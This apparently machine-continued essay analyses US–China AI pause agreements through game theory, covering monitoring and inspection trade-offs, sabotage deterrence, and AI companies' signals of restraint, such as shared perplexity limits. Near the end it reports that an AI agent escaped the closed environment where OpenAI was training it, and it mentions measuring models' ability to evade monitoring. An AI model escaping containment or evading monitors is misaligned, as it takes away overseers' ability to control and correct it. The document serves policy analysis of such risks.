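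The two countries could also agree to do the same amount of safety research and to verify it. In Gan's simulations, this cuts the risk of an AI catastrophe during and after a 36-month joint pause by about a third. Cooperation is then worth slightly more (2.6 instead of 2.5), so cheating is less tempting and both sides will pay more for monitoring. The critical window falls to 5.44 months, and cooperation lasts through month 25.5.

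In this model, monitoring can deter cheating even when cheating would probably succeed. At the start of the pause, a 32 per cent chance of catching a breakout in time is enough to make cheating unprofitable on average, but a country that cheated anyway would succeed 68 per cent of the time. Cutting that success rate to 10 per cent would take about six times as much monitoring, more than three times what either side would pay for. A government that feared for its survival might still insist on a risk as low as 10 per cent.

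### Evenly matched rivals

A weaker follower depends heavily on diffusion, which fades as it catches up and doesn't increase with more chips, while a stronger one can rely on its own research, which doesn't fade and speeds up as compute grows. If B had as much compute as A but was still six months behind, it would catch up in 4.4 months even without diffusion. Deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring as in the main example. No agreement could begin at the standard cost, but at half that cost the critical window is 3.45 months, so one could.

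If the two countries are also equal in capability, any secret progress puts the cheater ahead at once, so how long cooperation lasts depends on how large a lead would be decisive. Suppose a decisive lead is the progress a country would make in 12 months at full speed. After a year's pause, the extra compute would let a cheater make that progress in about seven months, and cooperation ends at month 12.4. If six months' progress is decisive, cooperation can't start at all.

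### The assumptions behind month 18.9

Gan's main calculation covers a breakout by the follower, but B fears a breakout by the leader. For that case, Gan assumes that B's window would always be 12 months. If it also shrank as A's compute grew, cooperation would end at month 12.4 here too.

The payoffs matter even more. Gan says that no evidence guides the values for survival and strategic control. The game's risks of catastrophe, 10 per cent if both countries pause and 40 per cent if both race, are also assumptions. In the simulations, racing carries an 80 per cent risk. If the game used the simulated risks, A would at first rather keep waiting than join so dangerous a race, so its threat to restart wouldn't deter B. Cooperation would become possible only from month 6.1, after safety research had made a race less dangerous, and would end at month 10.4. If the estimated danger were much lower,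 avoiding a race would be worth so little that cooperation would end almost immediately.

Many of the technical inputs come from AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, which estimates that the United States leads China by four to eight months and that China would need about a year to catch up if American development halted. Both estimates are forecasters' judgements. The rate of compute growth is also an assumption. If compute doubled every three months, cooperation would end earlier, at month 10.9.

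Some of Gan's other assumptions may make the problem look harder than it is. Gan assumes B can restart its whole programme in secret, but inspectors at its large data centres would make that difficult. If B could secretly use only 1.5 per cent of its chips, catching up in the 100-point example would take about 31 months instead of 12.5. Gan also treats being overtaken during the pause as decisive, but a temporary lead matters only if its holder can use it, for instance to disarm a rival. In one simulation, A waits out all 36 months while B cheats, and A still reaches the top of the capability scale first.

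On the other hand, Gan counts the financial cost of monitoring but not the harm to security from the secrets it exposes. Doubling the cost rules out an agreement, so including that harm could change the result. Even when the cost is low enough for an agreement, both countries could still race, because each will race if it expects the other to.

I would trust the direction of these results much more than the dates.

 

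### A crisis that lasts days

Over a ten-day crisis, compute that doubles every six months grows by only about 4 per cent, and B's one-year catch-up time shortens by about three days. The length of the window when the crisis begins therefore matters more than these changes during it.

Monitoring that works over years gives little reassurance over days. At the level of monitoring that deters a breakout at the start of Gan's pause, monitors would have about a 1 per cent chance of finding an existing breakout within ten days. B would therefore learn almost nothing from ten days without a finding. It would need to see something that changes at once, such as a campus going cold.

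A short pause is also safer for the country that offers it. In Gan's model, a paused country keeps its lead if

the smaller of (D + ℓ) and R < rival's catch-up time

where D is the time it takes to detect a breakout, ℓ the time it takes to restart, and R the time left in the pause. If A pauses for 60 days, R is at most two months, less than half the time that even the evenly matched follower needs. A could therefore offer the pause without monitoring B at all. But B gets only a short delay in return, and if A renews the pause repeatedly while adding chips, each renewal gives B less protection than the last.

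Two governments that had not prepared might have to use blunt methods. AI Futures Project suggests that each might have to temporarily shut down the large majority of its AI chips.

### Why restraint gets harder to arrange

Gan counts time from the start of the pause, but Barnett argues that delay before a pause also matters. Chips are spreading through smuggling and legal sales, and researchers are learning to train one model across several small sites. Better algorithms also reduce the compute needed to reach a given capability, by a factor of between 3 and 60 a year in the estimates Barnett cites.

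Suppose training a dangerous model takes 100,000 chips today. At the slowest of those rates, it would take about 11,000 chips two years from now and 3,700 in three years, when the site could be too small for satellites to find reliably. At the fastest rate, it would take fewer than 10,000 within about seven months.

Gan's pause stops this kind of research, but Barnett expects a ban on it to be hard to enforce. Inspectors could interview the fairly small number of researchers able to advance the field, though interviews would help much less once AI could do the research. If research continued in secret, the response window would shrink faster than Gan calculates.

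Barnett also sorts the obstacles by whether governments could undo them. A state that refuses inspectors can change its mind, but nobody can undo the discovery of a better algorithm. There is no clear point of no return, so governments might find out only afterwards that they had waited too long. Barnett therefore wants them to start tracking chips now, keep chip manufacturing concentrated in a few places, and require new chips to report their location. A and B could not do much of this during a crisis.

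### Plan A's growing stock of chips

Plan A, the scenario for a joint American and Chinese slowdown in the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, involves a much longer pause. *AI 2040* calls it a recommendation, not a prediction. The two countries reach an agreement in 2029, pause in 2035 when AI matches top human experts, and resume in 2040. Each side's auditors work in the other's data centres.

The plan's supporters also worry that a pause could last too long. *Introducing Plan A* points out that arms agreements tend to collapse, and reports an estimate that a hidden project with 1.5 per cent of a country's compute could gain a decisive advantage in somewhat more than a decade.

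Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* describes a more immediate danger, that one side might misuse the chips everyone knows about. Plan A holds back software while compute grows about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that each tenfold increase in compute makes an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves AI, about five times faster. An explosion that would have taken a year without that growth could take about two weeks in 2033 and perhaps a day in 2040, which would be too fast for monitors who needed several days to notice it.

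The figures Forethought quotes imply that compute would grow more slowly during the 2035–2040 pause itself, doubling roughly every 18 months, a third of the rate Gan assumes. At that rate, B's catch-up time in the 100-point example would stay above 6.89 months for about four years. But by 2035 both countries would have so many chips that the window would probably be much shorter than 12 months when the pause began.

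Plan A proposes mutually assured compute destruction. Each country would put nearly all its data centres where the other can destroy them, with American ones in Mongolia and Chinese ones in Canada, and the chips would need regular permission from the rival to keep running. This resembles Patell and Guest's idea of depositing chips abroad. Forethought's greatest doubt is whether a government would carry out the threat to destroy a cheating rival's data centres, since it would expect to lose its own in return and the rival might already have copied its model weights elsewhere.

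Forethought leans towards starting the other way round, by banning new chips and chip factories and letting software improve slowly. In Gan's model, B's catch-up time would then no longer shrink during a full pause. It would also start above 12 months, since even halving the growth of B's research capacity raises it to 13.3 months. But better software can leak to secret projects more easily than chips can, and Forethought isn't sure which approach is safer.

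A freeze on new compute would be easier for B to check than a freeze on training. A could still secretly install new chips in existing buildings, but B would probably spot a giant new site by satellite long before A could use all of it.

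## Could greater visibility make a crisis worse?

Nearly every way for A to prove its restraint lets B see more of A's AI programme, whether through satellites, power meters, inspectors or advance notice of training runs. This could calm B by correcting mistaken fears, but it could also show B what to attack, what to copy and how fast it has to race.

As before, B holds off as long as its expected loss from being exploited is no greater than its expected loss from war. Greater visibility can change both sides of this comparison. Suppose B thinks there is an 18 per cent chance that A will exploit it, and would lose 100 if A did and 20 in a war. B holds off, because 18 is less than 20. A then lets B visit its data centres, and B lowers its estimate to 12 per cent. But the visit also shows B where the power and cooling are weakest, so B's generals think they could wreck the programme in one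 night and lose only 10 in a war. B would now do better to attack, because 12 is more than 10, even though it trusts A more.

In her essay in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), the political scientist Sarah Kreps argues for greater visibility. She expects the greatest danger in the years before artificial general intelligence arrives, when states can't tell how far their rivals have got. She compares this to the period from 1945 to 1962, when similar uncertainty contributed to crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba. She would even accept faster progress if governments could follow it through published test results and the amount of compute in use. But the Cuban crisis began when American aircraft photographed the missiles, so better information can also start a crisis.

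In the same collection, the strategist Karl Mueller warns that openness may reduce a rival's suspicions while making it better able to attack.

### Deterrence by sabotage

One proposal would use the threat of attack to keep the peace. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, describes a standoff called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. The name echoes mutual assured destruction, in which neither nuclear power attacks because the other could destroy it in return. Under MAIM, a state that sees a rival making a bid for AI dominance sabotages the project before it can succeed, perhaps with cyberattacks or, at the extreme, missiles. If every government expects this, none should make such a bid.

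Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang want states to prepare for sabotage, talk to each other, and build data centres far from cities so that an attack would kill fewer people. They don't expect the standoff to last for decades. They also think the standoff would give states a reason to accept more transparency and verification, because a state that could prove its data centre was harmless would be less likely to have it attacked.

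MAIM requires each side to judge how close a rival's unfinished project is to success, which is much harder than noticing an attack, as mutual assured destruction requires. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) gives four reasons to doubt that states could do it. Chips and data centres are poor measures of progress that comes from better algorithms. A breakthrough might come too fast for anyone to react. Many laboratories are working at once, including at least a dozen in the United States. And a spy who can tell how far a project has got may also be able to steal its methods, which gives the state being spied on good reason to fight back.

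### A false alarm and a missed breakout

AI Frontiers describes a hypothetical false alarm in which the United States notices that China is stockpiling advanced chips. American officials conclude that China is surging ahead and begin sabotage, but China was preparing a nationwide cloud computing service.

This could happen even if the analysts reasoned well. Suppose, using invented numbers, that they start with a 10 per cent estimate that China is making a bid for dominance. They would have a 90 per cent chance of seeing a stockpile if it were, and a 30 per cent chance if it weren't. Seeing the stockpile should raise their estimate to 25 per cent. If Washington would lose 100 units from exploitation and 20 from war, it would strike whenever the estimate was above 20 per cent. It would therefore strike in this case, with a 75 per cent chance of hitting a harmless project.

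The analysts might also see that the chips are going to regional sites with ordinary customers. If they expect this in eight out of ten cloud projects but only two out of ten bids for dominance, their estimate of the probability of a bid for dominance should fall to about 8 per cent.

| What Washington can see | Its estimate of a bid for dominance | What it does |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 10% | Holds off |
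| The stockpile | 25% | Strikes |
| The stockpile and how China uses it | 8% | Holds off |

In this example, partial visibility is worse than either no visibility or much greater visibility. This matters for AI because a rival can see buildings and estimate chip stocks much more easily than it can tell what the chips are being used for.

The United States could miss a breakout if a Chinese laboratory found a model design that needed a fifth of the usual computation, cutting a training run from 100 days to 20. American satellites would show the same busy campus as the month before. An informant's report might take three weeks to reach Washington, and analysts might take two more to check it. By then it would be day 35, and the laboratory would have had 15 days to copy the finished model to other sites. With the old design, Washington would have had 65 days left to act.

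If Washington struck on weaker evidence, it could catch more breakouts but would also hit more harmless projects. AI Frontiers warns that each side would also expect the other to lower its standard, and so might attack first. A state that feared sabotage could try to hide its progress with disinformation, which would make its rival's judgements even less reliable.

The AI Frontiers critique goes too far in places. Its main example of a surprise is R1, which DeepSeek had publicly previewed two months before its release. Its most extreme scenario, in which AI becomes superintelligent within minutes, hours or days, would defeat almost any policy that relied on a human response. The critique still argues that MAIM could work if states tracked algorithms, talent and energy as well as chips, and agreed on clear thresholds for action.

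Clear thresholds might not be enough. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) points out that somebody may always fail to get the message, and that improving hardware and algorithms would probably make this kind of deterrence temporary. But it also says that deterrence could buy time for safety research, and that an unrestrained race carries its own risk of escalation.

### Why states refuse inspectors

If inspectors could look everywhere, cheating would be very hard to hide, and both sides could save the cost of an arms race. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) explains why states seldom agree to such inspections. An agreement has to reveal enough to catch cheating, but not so much that the inspecting state would do better to attack, using what it has learned.

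In a simplified version of their model, A has no reason to cheat as long as

chance that B finds out × A's loss if the deal ends ≥ chance that cheating succeeds × A's gain from success − cost of cheating.

B finds out if its monitors catch A or if A succeeds, since success in the model is obvious at once. Suppose that a secret programme has a 20 per cent chance of success in any month. A would gain 50 from success, lose 2 by making the attempt, and lose another 20 if the deal ended. To deter A, B's monitors have to catch at least 25 per cent of unsuccessful attempts. Suppose also that catching more than 50 per cent would take such deep access that B would rather attack than keep the deal. Any level of monitoring between 25 and 50 per cent would then deter A without making B prefer to attack.

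If better AI doubled the chance of success to 40 per cent, the monitors would have to catch 83 per cent. No level of access would then satisfy both sides. But Coe and Vaynman find that if inspections revealed only whether a side was cheating, some agreement would always be possible, however tempting it was to cheat.

Iraq shows what can happen when a state refuses intrusive inspections. It had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996, though it planned to resume them once sanctions ended. Saddam Hussein's government still obstructed the most intrusive inspections because it believed the United States would use what inspectors learned to help overthrow it. American intelligence agencies knew Iraq was good at concealment, so finding little evidence of weapons didn't reassure them. Coe and Vaynman think this continued suspicion contributed to the American invasion in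 2003.

*Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (2026) describes a simple game in which a defender is worse off, on average, when it has a way to prove its strength. Without proof, the attacker doesn't know whether the defender is strong or weak. It expects to gain 0.5 from a major attack, 1.5 from a minor one and 1 from not attacking, so it makes a minor attack. If the defender has an AI system it can use to prove publicly that it is strong, a strong defender does so and the attacker stays away. But when the attacker sees no proof, it concludes that the defender is weak and makes a major attack.

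The same could happen with restraint. Once some states let inspectors into their data centres, a restrained state that keeps inspectors out to protect its secrets looks more like it is deceiving others.

Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections of its forces because it feared they would reveal weaknesses. France insisted on inspections because it couldn't otherwise be sure that Germany remained weaker. The great powers had more success in limiting large warships, which their spies could count without inspections. Coe and Vaynman find a similar pattern in the Cold War, when most agreements covered weapons that each superpower could monitor on its own.

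### Is AI too widely used to inspect?

How much an inspection exposes depends partly on the technology. In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) studied 24 technologies that modern states have used to arm themselves. For each, they asked how easily a rival can tell the military version from the civilian one, and how widely armed forces and civilian industry use the technology.

| | Few uses | Many uses |
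| --- | --- | --- |
| Military version easy to recognise | Long-range missiles: states could choose among several ways to verify limits | Warships and aircraft: states relied on intelligence or restricted inspections |
| Military version hard to recognise | Nuclear technology: states accepted intrusive inspections | Drones, cyber weapons and space systems: almost no agreements |

Nuclear inspections were acceptable partly because they revealed little about a country's other forces. In 1967 West German officials worried that Soviet inspectors would steal industrial secrets from West Germany's nuclear plants. But they also recognised that inspections would let Moscow confirm that the country wasn't building a bomb, which gave Moscow less reason to attack.

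Vaynman and Volpe place AI in what they call the dead zone, because military and civilian systems can look identical from outside and an inspector who examined the software might learn about many other weapons and products. They suggest that states regulate what others do with AI instead of what they possess, though a state would then discover a violation only after the damage was done. In their 2025 essay, they propose that leading states and companies form a cartel to make military AI easier to recognise, for example by requiring it to run on distinct hardware.

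In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) accept most of this argument for AI in general but not for superintelligence, by which they mean AI that vastly exceeds human performance at nearly all mental tasks. A project to build superintelligence would need the very largest data centres, and nothing else in the economy would depend on the project until it succeeded. If a state kept its largest training sites separate from its military computers, inspectors could examine the training without learning much about the military. Katzke and Futerman admit that this would become harder if developers could spread a training run across many sites or use far fewer chips.

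They also think that inspections wouldn't have to be very thorough. In their game, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. A state that races alone gets 2, and one that holds back alone gets 0. (Their table swaps the 2 and the 0, which contradicts their explanation.) With these payoffs, a state does better to hold back if it thinks there is more than a one-in-nine chance that its rival will too.

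This result depends heavily on giving holding back alone a value of 0, only slightly worse than a race. Katzke and Futerman assume that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, which would make holding back alone a disaster. If its value were −100, a state would need to be about 93 per cent sure that its rival would hold back before doing so itself, and inspections would have to reveal far more.

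Separating the sites is still a good idea, since it would reduce what inspectors could learn by accident. Its main drawback is that B might be more willing to bomb a site used only for the project it fears than a campus that also serves hospitals and banks.

### Revealing an ability without giving it away

*Invisible Doomsday Machines* (Green and Long, 2017) points out that some military capabilities, unlike tanks, fail once an enemy knows how they work. In the 1960s the United States became very good at tracking Soviet missile submarines. It kept this secret until a spy ring told Moscow, and then took years to recover even part of the ability.

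Green and Long (2020) find in *Conceal or Reveal* that a state is more likely to reveal a secret capability if it might be able to replace it and doubts that its rival could counter it. In 1983, after a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner, the Reagan administration revealed that it had been intercepting Soviet air defence radio. The method was useful but not unique, and changing Soviet procedures would have been slow and expensive. By contrast, the United States reportedly kept quiet in the early 1980s about CANOPY WING, a programme to disrupt Soviet military command, because Moscow could have fixed the weaknesses it targeted fairly easily.

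A state can also reveal what a weapon does while hiding how it works. In the 1980s the United States let the Soviet Union learn that American stealth aircraft worked, while apparently feeding it false technical details. In 1988 the CIA still had no evidence of a Soviet system to counter the aircraft. Holmes (2020), in *Article Review 145*, therefore argues that concealing and revealing are not strict alternatives.

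These were attempts to show strength, but the same reasoning suggests what A would be willing to disclose about its AI. A loses much more by explaining a new training method, which B could copy within weeks, than by confirming the location of a campus that B has already photographed. So A will be most reluctant to disclose its algorithms, which B would need to understand to judge A's capability. B may also suspect that a disclosure is a trick. Mahnken notes in *Selective Disclosure* that a state can reveal a weapon to make competitors waste money on countermeasures.

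Disclosing some cyber capabilities, however, is itself an act of restraint. On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced that an unreleased model had found thousands of previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and browser. Suppose A's government found similar flaws in B's power grid and told B about them. B could confirm the flaws and repair them, and A could no longer use them. Even if A were only feigning restraint, it would give up part of its planned attack. But B would also learn how good A's models were at finding flaws, and would wonder how many others A had kept secret.

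### Daley's three warnings

Even a modest agreement to declare large training runs in advance would face several of these difficulties. Daley draws three warnings from the history of arms control. One, from Coe and Vaynman, is that the access needed to prove compliance also exposes secrets.

Better monitoring also makes better spying possible. Even brief reports that A's training runs had stayed below a limit could reveal how often its developers experiment. Records of when chips were out of service could show how reliable A's compute is. B could compare all this with satellite images, hiring and research papers to work out when A's next model is due.

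The remaining warning, from Nancy Gallagher's history of nuclear verification, is that science can't settle how much checking is enough. During the Cold War, experts knew that a country could muffle a nuclear test by setting it off in a large underground cavity. Opponents of a test ban assumed conditions that made this easy, while supporters stressed the difficulty and the consequences of being caught. Both sides had real technical arguments. Daley expects similar disputes about AI, such as whether a country could split a banned training run among several companies.

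Together, the three problems produce the cycle Daley fears, in which A's secrecy leads B to demand stricter checks, and those demands make A more secretive. His main remedy is filterability, which means keeping proof of compliance separate from A's other secrets. Researchers have measured and reduced leaks in six narrow tasks, but stopping a hostile intelligence service would be much harder. Daley also wants the two countries' experts to test monitoring methods together before negotiations begin, so that opponents can't raise a new technical objection each time an agreement is close. An international group of scientists did this for nuclear testing, but it took two decades.

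States have sometimes escaped the cycle. In 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to eliminate their medium-range land-based missiles and accepted very intrusive inspections to prove they had done so. Vaynman and Volpe note that the treaty limited the exposure by ending the inspections after a set period. An AI agreement could similarly admit inspectors only for the duration of a 60-day shutdown.

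### The case against AI arms control

Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, think the United States shouldn't pursue an AI arms control treaty. They argue that American courts would make American companies obey it, while the Chinese Communist Party would make sure Chinese companies didn't. China is also behind in leading models and chips, so it would gain if everyone else slowed down. In their view, an unscrupulous state learns more from a treaty's disclosures than an honest one does.

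They doubt that verification could solve this, because the same model can write a legal brief and then a phishing campaign without any visible change. (They disclose that Anthropic's Claude largely wrote this part of the article.) Instead, they want the United States to move as fast as possible and deny China chips, manufacturing tools, software and talent. They cite estimates that the West's control over these inputs could last another five to ten years.

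Their worry about unequal compliance is reasonable, and a treaty that relied on good faith would be bad for Washington. But their policy weakens their case against verification. They say inspections and ceilings can't work for computing time, yet they want strict controls on chips, including those already in use around the world. If governments could track chips well enough to keep them from China, they could also count many of those chips for an agreement.

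Their main historical example has a similar problem. By their own account, other countries knew that Germany was violating the Treaty of Versailles but lacked the will to respond, so neither improving monitoring nor abandoning it would have helped. The example does suggest that states should agree in advance on how to respond to a violation.

Inspections could also test Dodge and Hochberg's claim about China. Coe and Vaynman expect a closed state to lose more from inspections than an open one, whose press and private companies already reveal much. If Beijing wanted a treaty only as cover for cheating, we would expect it to resist intrusive inspections. Its refusal wouldn't prove that it planned to cheat, as Iraq's case shows, but its acceptance would be some evidence against the claim. Vaynman says that rivals that expect deception do sometimes agree to intensive verification.

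The biggest omission in Dodge and Hochberg's argument is how China would react to losing the race. In *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, Martin and Kelly (2026) argue that mutual restraint is the rational choice for each state. Even if they are wrong, a country facing a decisive disadvantage might attack first. A faster American programme would increase that risk unless Washington could also reassure Beijing.

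### When disclosure calms a rival

Disclosure is most likely to calm B when it reveals how A is using its AI, gives B little help in planning an attack, and arrives before B has decided that war is coming. In other circumstances, the same disclosure can alarm B.

| What A discloses | More likely to calm B if | More likely to alarm B if |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Its sites | B already knew about most of them | They give B a short list of targets |
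| Its chip stock | B can also see what the chips are doing | B sees only that the stock is growing |
| A halted training run | B can check the halt within days | B thinks A stopped because the model is finished |
| A new ability | Disclosing it makes it useless as a weapon | It makes a decisive advantage look closer |
| Its records | They show little except compliance | They help B copy A's methods or predict its next model |

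If A kept spare capacity at other sites, B would gain less from destroying any one of them. But this would also make a shutdown less convincing, because A could continue its work elsewhere. Mueller writes that a state can't maximise both the protection that deters an attack and the vulnerability that reassures a rival.

Timing matters because B can use the same map to check A's promises in peacetime and to choose targets in a crisis. If A and B had exchanged lists of sites and chips years before their dispute over the island, B would have known what normal activity looked like, and A would have had time to protect its weak points. If A waited until B's generals had drawn up a plan to bomb A's data centres, switching off a campus that B had already found would be safer than revealing new ones.

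## Can AI companies signal restraint?

In the examples so far, country A's government has decided what to train, pause or disclose. In the United States, private companies make most of these decisions, and they have two audiences. Rival companies want to know whether they can slow down without losing their place in the market, while foreign governments want to know whether anybody will use the models against them. If an American company holds back a new chatbot for six months, its competitors gain customers, but a government that fears American cyberattacks can't tell from the delay whether anybody will use the model to attack it.

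### Two signals from 2023

*Decoding Intentions*, the October 2023 CSET report that sorted AI measures into four kinds of cost, includes a case study of how companies released large language models, the technology behind chatbots. The case study counts two of the companies' acts as costly signals.

When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it published a system card, a long document describing the model's faults and what the company had done about them. Producing the card took time, and admitting to the faults risked embarrassment. Anthropic had kept its chatbot, Claude, off the market until another company released a similarly capable product. CSET treated the lost sales as instalment costs, which Anthropic could not recover later, and saw the delay as a way to avoid the corner-cutting that ChatGPT's release seemed to have provoked.

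Helen Toner, who co-wrote the report, sat on OpenAI's board at the time. Sam Altman, the chief executive, complained to her that the report criticised OpenAI and praised its competitor, so at least one company cared how outsiders read these signals.

Anthropic's delay in releasing Claude only partly meets the test for a costly signal. A company determined to dominate the market would have lost more by waiting than one that wasn't. But Anthropic delayed only the release, not its research, so a company feigning restraint could have spent the same months training a stronger model. Competitors also had little chance to respond, because Anthropic didn't publicly explain the delay until it was nearly over.

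Holding back frontier models and publishing system cards have both become weaker signals of restraint. Dustin Moskovitz, an early investor in Anthropic, understood from its chief executive, Dario Amodei, that the company wouldn't release models well ahead of everyone else's. Anthropic never made this a firm public promise, and *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) notes that by 2026 the company was releasing models that pushed the frontier forward. System cards remained a useful signal for longer, but publishing one no longer set a company apart once all the leading developers did so. Omitting one then became more informative. OpenAI published no system card for GPT-4.1 in April 2025, saying it wasn't a frontier model.

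Amodei says that Anthropic has often given up revenue or large parts of its lead for its mission. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) accepts that the company sometimes does the right thing even when this hurts it in the near term, but says that at other times it doesn't. This mixed record makes it hard for a competitor to predict what Anthropic will do next.

### Perplexity as a yardstick

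In late 2026 the two companies began to discuss a limit that would apply to both. On 22 November Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) that developers compare their models by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text.

A language model handles text in small pieces called tokens, each usually a word or part of a word. It gives a probability to every token that might come next. To find its perplexity, a developer checks what probability it gave to the tokens that actually came next:

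log-perplexity = average of −ln(probability given to the correct token)

perplexity = e^(log-perplexity)

Suppose a weak model predicts two tokens and gives the correct ones probabilities of 1/2 and 1/8. The negative logarithms are 0.69 and 2.08. Their average, the log-perplexity, is 1.39, so the perplexity is 4. The model did as well as if it had been choosing among four equally likely tokens each time. A stronger model that gives 1/2 to both correct tokens has a log-perplexity of 0.69 and a perplexity of 2.

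Developers also call log-perplexity "pretraining loss". They measure it after pretraining, when a model has learnt from a huge body of text but has not yet gone through reinforcement learning.

Pachocki published this figure for 13 OpenAI models, measured on material from the company's own codebase that it had kept out of training. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) calculate that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since. A drop of 0.1 would take about eight months at the new rate, compared with four and a half years at the old one. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) reports the philosopher Toby Ord's concern that the change in rate could be an artefact of measurement, and adds that OpenAI admits the test set is small.

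Pachocki expects further transformative abilities to appear at a log-perplexity of about 0.68 to 0.70. He wants developers to agree on limits that none will cross until people can better understand and monitor what AI does.

On 30 November Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, took up the idea in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They proposed limits on how far superintelligence may exceed human ability, and said these could loosen as safety methods improve. To pass each limit, a developer would have to show that its safeguards were adequate. Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they didn't say where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a company that broke it. Downes (2026), in a commentary with the same title as OpenAI's post, called the post a fancy way of saying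 there are no limits. This criticism is fair to Altman and Brockman but a little harsh on Pachocki, who had at least named a range in which he expects trouble.

### Anthropic's objections

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan 2026). He published Anthropic's loss curve and welcomed the idea of shared measures, but argued that loss alone would make a poor limit. His best evidence comes from OpenAI's models, which Anthropic scored on its internal version of a general capability index. The figures below are the ones Faisal reports.

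| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | About 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.88 | 137 |

If developers had agreed not to go below a loss of 0.89, the limit would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed the more capable o3. Lorica (2026) explains in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that much of o3's advantage over GPT-4o came from reinforcement learning. Loss doesn't measure that stage of training.

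Mowshowitz notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 differ little in loss, although OpenAI released them almost three years apart. For most of that time, a limit based on loss would have missed nearly all of the company's progress. Pretraining began to improve quickly again with GPT-5.3, so loss is a more useful measure now than it would have been in 2024.

Kaplan also thinks companies could cheat while giving up almost nothing. According to *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site Phoenix (凤凰网), he argues that a developer could change its training so that the loss looks worse while the model stays just as strong. Zach Stein-Perlman made much the same point in a comment on Davidmanheim's *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (2026). Davidmanheim agreed that a company could do this deliberately, but thought most other measures would be even easier to game.

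Even honest companies would have trouble comparing their figures. Suppose two equally good models predict the same sentence, and the negative logarithms of the token probabilities add up to 12 for each. Log-perplexity is that total divided by the number of tokens, so a model whose software splits the sentence into 12 tokens gets 1.0, while one whose software splits it into 15 gets 0.8 and seems better. Davidmanheim says Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, so Anthropic would reach a simple limit first. OpenAI employees replied that this is easy to adjust for, and they are probably right, since developers could average over characters instead of tokens. Developers would also have to test on the same text, which OpenAI and Anthropic don't do now.

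Kaplan also worries that limiting pretraining would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which he considers more likely to produce AI that departs from what people intend. 凤凰网 reports that Anthropic has thousands of environments for this kind of training and has evidence that faulty ones contributed to recent incidents.

Kaplan would prefer to track three things alongside loss: what a fully trained model can do, how well it can evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. These cover far more of what a rival would fear. But they depend more on the judgement of whoever runs the tests, so he wants independent auditors working inside the companies.

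### What did each act cost?

| Act | Cost to the company | Judgement |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Altman and Brockman's call for limits | None until somebody sets one | Cheap talk |
| OpenAI's loss figures | Competitors can see where it stands | Useful disclosure at some cost |
| OpenAI's September pause | Lost time on its best models | Costly, but ambiguous |
| Anthropic's loss figures | Smaller, because OpenAI went first | Useful disclosure |
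| Anthropic's six-week delay | A later start on its next model | A modest costly signal |

Altman and Brockman wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control. A company with no intention of slowing down could have written the same. AI companies would find it harder to go back on their word if they agreed on a numerical limit and let somebody check that they kept to it.

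Pachocki acknowledged that OpenAI's figures would help competitors. A company secretly trying to pull ahead would have had more reason to hide that its models were improving seven times faster than before. But such a company might have published the figures anyway, because such rapid improvement could attract investors and new staff.

OpenAI also says it stopped training and testing its most capable models in September, "at a real competitive cost", after an AI agent escaped from the closed environment where the company was training it. Even a reckless company might pause after an accident like that, if only to repair the environment. Competitors would have learnt more about OpenAI's restraint if it had paused without an accident.

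Anthropic seems to have signalled restraint in late November when, according to Faisal, it delayed pretraining its next model by six weeks because of concerns about AI improving itself. Losing six weeks matters in such a fast race. But Kaplan's own argument limits what competitors can conclude from the delay, since Anthropic could have used the time to strengthen its existing models through reinforcement learning.

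The exchange of figures may be the most encouraging part. Anthropic had been much more secretive in early November. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), by the evaluation group METR, examined how far AI was speeding up the company's research, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying the evidence could help other developers. Nathan Calvin, whom Mowshowitz quotes, strongly suspected that it included Anthropic's own loss figures. Anthropic published those figures a month later, twelve days after OpenAI had published its own, and Kaplan said he was responding in kind. This resembles the graduated steps that Osgood proposed for the superpowers, though the companies have so far exchanged information and not restraint.

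A foreign government could learn something quite different from these disclosures. Faisal reports that Anthropic trained most of its 2026 models, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations each, far fewer than outsiders had assumed. If an H100 chip performs about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, then

10²⁶ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁴ × 30,000 chips × 86,400 seconds a day) ≈ 96 days.

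So a site with 30,000 H100s could train such a model in just over three months. Satellites might miss a site of that size if its owner tried to hide it. B may therefore become more worried about A's secret sites, even though Anthropic was trying to be open.

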